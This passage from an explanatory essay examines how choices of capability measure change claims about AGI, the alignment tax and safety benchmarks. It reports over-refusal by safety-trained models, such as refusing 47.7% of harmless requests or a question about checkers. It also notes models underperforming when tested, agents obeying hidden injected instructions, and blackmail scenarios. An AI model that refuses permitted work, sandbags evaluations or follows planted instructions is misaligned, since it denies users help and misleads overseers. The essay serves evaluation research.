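
Aguilera Briones then considers the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the first kind of definition, which has the lowest ratings, can support this claim. The claim sounds stronger than it is because the comparison with a well-educated adult comes from Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to match that adult across the whole range of abilities, including memory. Someone who makes the claim can choose tasks that leave memory out.

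The author alone chose the definitions, devised the criteria and did the scoring, and acknowledges that independent raters still need to try the method. Other raters might well change some entries in the table, but this wouldn't affect the main argument, which depends only on the fact that definitions with different units can give different answers about the same system.

The paper counts learning efficiency against the claim because scores in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition were low. That evidence is now out of date, since the 2026 winner and Astra have done far better on ARC Prize's tests. ARC Prize still rejects the claim, but now because its definition covers more than its benchmark measures.

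The paper also recommends recording who wrote a definition, who profits if it is met, who certifies the result and who may change the definition. These details matter when a contract or regulation depends on whether AGI has been achieved. OpenAI, for example, wrote the definition in its charter, sells the model and reports many of the model's scores. This is a good reason to have someone else decide whether the definition has been met, even if the scores are correct.

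Evidence that a system met every serious definition of AGI could still end the dispute, because the system would count as AGI whichever definition people chose. Astra had not met them all, because its work still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

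## How the choice of definition changes a measured safety trade-off

Developers who make a model safer want to know how much capability the change cost. The usual measure is the alignment tax, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define as capability before safety training minus capability afterwards:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D)$$

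Here θ<sub>pre</sub> and θ<sub>safe</sub> are the model before and after the training, D is a set of test tasks, and Φ is the developer's chosen measure of capability. The tax is positive if the model lost capability by this measure and negative if it gained.

The formula does not specify Φ, so different definitions of intelligence can give different taxes. In the next example, which uses invented figures, three teams test one model before and after the same safety training.

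| Measure of capability | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on an exam | 80% | 79% | 1 point |
| How often raters prefer the model to a fixed rival | 50% | 60% | −10 points |
| Distinct answers in ten samples | 6 | 2 | 4 answers |

The first team reports that safety training slightly reduced the model's capability, the second that it improved the model, and the third that it made the model's answers two-thirds less varied. All three are correct. A clinic that wants exam-style answers would hardly notice the change, but a novelist who asks for ten plots would probably prefer the model as it was before safety training.

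The unit also affects the result, even with a single measure. Suppose a test has two options per question, so guessing gets 50%, and a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 82% in French and from 56% to 53% in a language with little text online. French loses more points, 8 against 3, but only accuracy above 50% reflects any knowledge, and the model loses a fifth of that in French and half in the other language. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) calculates the loss both ways for 101 languages. In plain points, Google's Gemma 4 loses 7.5 in the languages with the least data and 11.3 in the middle group, so the languages with the least data appear less affected. The paper attributes this to their low starting scores, which leave few points to lose.

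### The first measurements

Researchers noticed early that safety measures could either lower or raise capability scores. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) discusses these effects as "taxes/bonuses" and tests a very mild safety measure, a prompt that encourages the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. On coding tests, the prompt made small models worse but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better. On Lambada, which asks a model to supply the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size.

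A few months later, OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, improved by one definition and got worse by another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was made. Contractors wrote good answers to users' requests and ranked the outputs of early versions. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce outputs that the second model would rank highly.

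Raters preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But accuracy fell on public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by adding training updates that made the model better at predicting its original training text, and raters liked the resulting model just as much.

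Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks. Raters preferred the resulting models to a common baseline in 27% and 30% of comparisons, against 73% for InstructGPT. The public tasks didn't resemble what customers wanted. About 46% of customers' requests were for generating text, and fewer than 4% were for classification.

### A large tax on reasoning

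The largest safety taxes in this literature come from models that reason at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two sets of examples, one with a long chain of reasoning before each refusal (SafeChain) and one with a short fixed text as the reasoning (DirectRefusal). They measured capability as accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and harm as the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

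| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

The tax was 7.1 points with one set of examples and 30.9 with the other. DirectRefusal may have taught the model to stop thinking early, which would lower its mathematics performance without removing mathematical knowledge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, suggests testing whether careful prompting or a few worked examples bring the ability back. If they do, the training has suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it.

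The result also depends on which model is used as the baseline. The model that s1.1-32B was trained from, which had no special training in reasoning, averaged 40.8 and gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions. Compared with that model, the SafeChain version was 15.5 points more accurate and nearly twice as likely to give a harmful answer. Training therefore appears to have made the model more capable and less safe over the whole process, but less capable and safer in the last step.

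Huang and colleagues suspect that the trade-off is unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but one of their own results fits that view poorly. SafeChain lowered another model's GPQA score from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model scored lower without becoming safer, which suggests that unsuitable training data caused at least some of the losses.

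### Attempts to reduce the tax

Several teams reported smaller safety taxes in 2026, nearly always using some measure of accuracy. Sun, Zhang and colleagues first measured the effect of ordinary safety training by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 safety examples and testing it on six general benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
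| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 71.1 | 70.0 | 1.1 |
| GPQA | Difficult science | 22.9 | 24.6 | −1.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 67.3 | 57.1 | 10.2 |
| HHH | Helpful, honest and harmless replies | 86.6 | 87.9 | −1.3 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with misleading wording | 46.3 | 41.9 | 4.4 |

A developer who checked only MMLU would conclude that the training barely reduced the model's capability, and would miss the large drop in its ability to follow users' instructions, which IFEval measures. The gain on GPQA means little, because random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. The score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 56.6 to 97.3, but two of the four safety scores fell.

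Their remedy adjusts each training step, which moves the model's weights in a direction that improves its safety. The method uses a few hundred examples of ordinary questions to estimate the directions that matter for general ability, then subtracts the part of each safety step that lies along them. With this change, the Llama model scored 60.3 on IFEval and 70.9 on MMLU, and its StrongREJECT score was still 94.8.

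The ordinary questions determine which abilities the method protects. When Sun and colleagues applied it to a Qwen model using only examples of helpfulness, the model kept its HHH score, but its SimpleQA score fell from 3.3 to 1.9. Using only examples of truthfulness kept SimpleQA at 3.2, but HHH and IFEval were lower than before. A developer's definition of capability therefore affects the model as well as the report about it, because the training preserves the abilities the developer included.

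A second team used a similar method. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, compare the safety step g with the direction r that improves reasoning, and change the step only if the two conflict:

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{\min(0,\; g \cdot r)}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r$$

For example, if g is (3, −1) and r is (0, 1), then g · r is −1, so the safety step would weaken reasoning somewhat. The corrected step is (3, 0), which keeps the rest of the safety gain. If g were (3, 1), the step would also help reasoning, and the formula would not change it.

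The paper defines the tax as the fall in reasoning performance or zero, whichever is larger, so the measure can't show a gain. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%, though one of the coding tests fell by 6 points. The paper describes the method as effectively eliminating the tax. But the same model refused 47.7% of harmless requests, up from 4.7% before training. If capability includes answering the questions people ask, the tax was 43 points. A second version, also trained on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refused 22.3%, a lower rate than three of the four rival methods. Its average safety score was 96.1, compared with 99.0 for the first version.

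Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mainly aimed to reduce over-refusal in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. In one of their examples, a model that had memorized safety rules refused to answer "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" because of possible harassment. Their own model, which can choose when to look up a document of 107 safety rules, gave advice on the game.

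A 14-billion-parameter model given the document refused 28.4% of harmless requests before it was trained to use the document well, and 5.8% afterward. Its average accuracy on five reasoning tests fell from 84.9% to 83.0%. Wang and colleagues combine safety, over-refusal and reasoning into one score, which rose from 83.4 to 91.4. An evaluator who looked only at reasoning would therefore report a loss of about 2 points, while one who used the combined score would report a gain of 8.

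Other proposals change what counts toward the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning, which again requires a definition of reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts engineering effort as well as lost capability, since developers are less likely to adopt a technique that is hard to build. Its method adds synthetic text about AI to the pretraining data and has only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

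### When a safety score measures capability

The safety side of a trade-off depends on definitions as much as the capability side does. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer, then compared how the capability score and each safety benchmark ranked the models. For this they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

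| Safety benchmark or measure | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI that surpasses people | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Matching human preferences | 0.79 |
| RMS calibration error | Knowing when it may be wrong | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
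| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A company could raise its score on these just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

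Small choices of metric can decide which group a benchmark falls into. Take two measures of calibration. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true, and it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. RMS calibration error, which compares stated confidence with the actual rate of success, had a correlation of only 0.20. Ren and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the Brier score into two parts:

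$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a_c(1 - a_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here c is the model's confidence and a<sub>c</sub> is the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. The second part is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Since lower is better, the more accurate model gets the better score, even though the score is supposed to measure honesty about a model's own limits.

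These correlations affect any measured trade-off. A developer who measures safety with TruthfulQA will usually see no apparent loss of capability as safety improves. A trade-off is almost guaranteed with WMDP, because a model gets a higher safety score for answering fewer questions correctly about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, and models with more general knowledge tend to answer more of those questions correctly.

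A property can be important even if its correlation is high. For example, a patient is safer with a model that avoids medical myths, whatever makes it avoid them. Ren and colleagues respond that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that making models bigger won't solve. They accept that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have a low correlation too.

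Comparing the same model before and after a safety technique, as studies of the alignment tax do, would also help, because a rise in its TruthfulQA score could not then come from switching to a larger model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such a convention would last, because researchers under pressure to raise a popular score have dropped similar ones before. They recommend measuring and reporting how strongly every new safety benchmark correlates with capability.

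### An audit of tests for AI agents

Safety tests for agents (models that act by using software tools) have some of the same problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four of these tests using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks to carry out.

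R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall R (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so R is 1. Its verdicts are correct as often as records are unsafe, so P equals that share, π. Substituting these values gives

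$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}$$

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97% of the safe records and caught roughly 55% of the unsafe ones, but its score of 0.702 barely beat the program's. If 90% of the records had been unsafe, the program would have scored 0.947.

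F1 does not directly count the safe records that a model correctly identifies as safe. A developer could therefore raise a weak model's F1 score by training it to flag every record as unsafe, which would make it useless as a monitor. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give that model 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

AgentHarm has a different weakness. Its safety score is one minus the share of the harmful task that the agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. The small Llama-3.1-8B scored highest among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, at 0.89, but it was also the worst at recognising safe behaviour on R-Judge, at 4%. Its AgentHarm score alone doesn't show how much of its safety was due to incompetence, and a model that is safe because it lacks skill may become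 unsafe when its developer improves it.

The audit also shows how easily a trade-off can appear by chance. Across all 18 models, the correlation between recognising safe records and doing well on AgentHarm was +0.02. Among the first seven, it was −0.64, which would have suggested that models that avoid false alarms are more likely to do harm. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The figure for all 18 is also uncertain, since leaving out a single developer's models could move it to −0.22 or +0.39.

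In one comparison, models with higher capability, measured by MMLU and GPQA, tended to do better at customer-service tasks for a shop (a correlation of +0.60 across 20 models) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models). Good behaviour therefore appears to rise with capability if an evaluator defines it as task success, but to fall if the evaluator defines it as restraint.

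The second result weakened to a correlation of −0.16 when the audit grew to 40 models. For the 19 added models alone, the correlation was +0.07. The evidence doesn't show that more capable models are generally more likely to blackmail people. Among the more capable models, scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, so a developer can evidently build a capable model that behaves well in these scenarios.

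### Why danger needs an upper bound

A developer who decides whether a model is safe to release needs to know the most it could do, and a benchmark score is evidence of the least. Suppose testers try k different prompts, harnesses and tools on a dangerous task, with success rates s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>k</sub>, and let C be the highest rate that anyone could get from the model. Leaving aside luck and leaked answers,

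$$C \ge \max(s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

A benchmark score is a lower bound on a model's capability. Another testing method can raise that bound but can never turn it into an upper bound. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, better harnesses raised models' scores a great deal. A model may also underperform when tested.

If a model fails a task in all of 300 independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would fail every time only about 5% of the time. But this limit applies only to the prompt and tools that the tester used, and a criminal with better tools may succeed more often.

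A large alignment tax can give false reassurance. Suppose safety training lowers a model's score on dangerous biology questions from 70% to 20% because it declines most of them. For a legitimate laboratory that relied on those answers, the tax is 50 points. But if someone can recover the answers with a clever prompt or further training, the model's dangerous capability is still at least 70%. The score in ordinary use is what matters to the laboratory, but the developer's safety team has to consider what a determined person could make the model do.

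An upper bound therefore needs an argument as well as a score. Testers can try hard to draw out the ability, estimate how much more an attacker might achieve, and leave a margin. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed this pattern by allowing the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds. For example, a model that succeeds in 20% of testers' attempts may be too close to a 50% threshold if better tools have tripled scores on similar tasks before, because the same gain could bring it to 60%.

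The thresholds in such policies concern particular dangers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research group, explains that the first version set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. An unofficial summary, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the example of a threshold for knowledge of biology relevant to making weapons. GovAI adds that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on frameworks of this kind.

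Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks, and substantially rewrote it in February (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, has sections on publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. A written report can include the argument needed to establish an upper bound, which no single score can provide.

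The WMDP results show that models with more general capability also tend to have more dangerous knowledge, but a rank correlation gives only the order of the models. A developer can't use a general intelligence score to determine whether the top model, or all of them, could help someone make a weapon. The relationship would also no longer hold if a developer removed the dangerous knowledge from a capable model or trained a weaker one specifically for biology. WMDP itself tests knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs.

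### Several measures or one number

Because the tax depends on how capability is measured, the obvious remedy is to publish several measures of capability with every safety result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, argues for measuring safety, user preferences and task usefulness together, because existing studies each capture a different part of the tax.

The practical objection to reporting several conflicting numbers is that somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and a single number can settle that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to stop training when the tax exceeds an acceptable threshold, typically a 2–5% fall on MMLU. This rule is clear and easy to apply, but the Llama model whose MMLU score fell by about 1 point while its instruction-following score fell by 10 would have passed.

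A large change on one test can dominate an average over many. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 20.2% for ordinary safety training on the Llama model, calculated as the mean percentage change across their ten safety and capability benchmarks. The score on one safety test, WildChat, rose from 15.8 to 50.0, an increase of 216%. Without that test, the average would have been a loss of 1.6%.

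Sun and colleagues' own method raised the average gain to 31.5%. Almost all of the improvement came from SimpleQA, where the model got 2.9% of questions right instead of 0.7%. That rise of about two percentage points on one very hard test affected the average more than any change on MMLU or IFEval. Sun and colleagues publish every score and warn readers not to draw conclusions from the average alone.

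Publishing more measures makes a false result more likely. If a developer runs 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of showing a false loss, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Critics and marketing departments can also pick out whichever losses or gains support their case. Developers can limit both problems by naming the important measures before training begins and reporting the uncertainty in each.

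A decision does need a rule, but the rule doesn't have to combine all the measurements into one number. A hospital could require that accuracy fall by no more than 2 points, that the model refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions, and that harmful errors stated confidently not increase. If two models qualify, it could choose the one patients prefer. Dangerous capabilities need separate limits, because a gain in coding doesn't make up for helping someone build a weapon.
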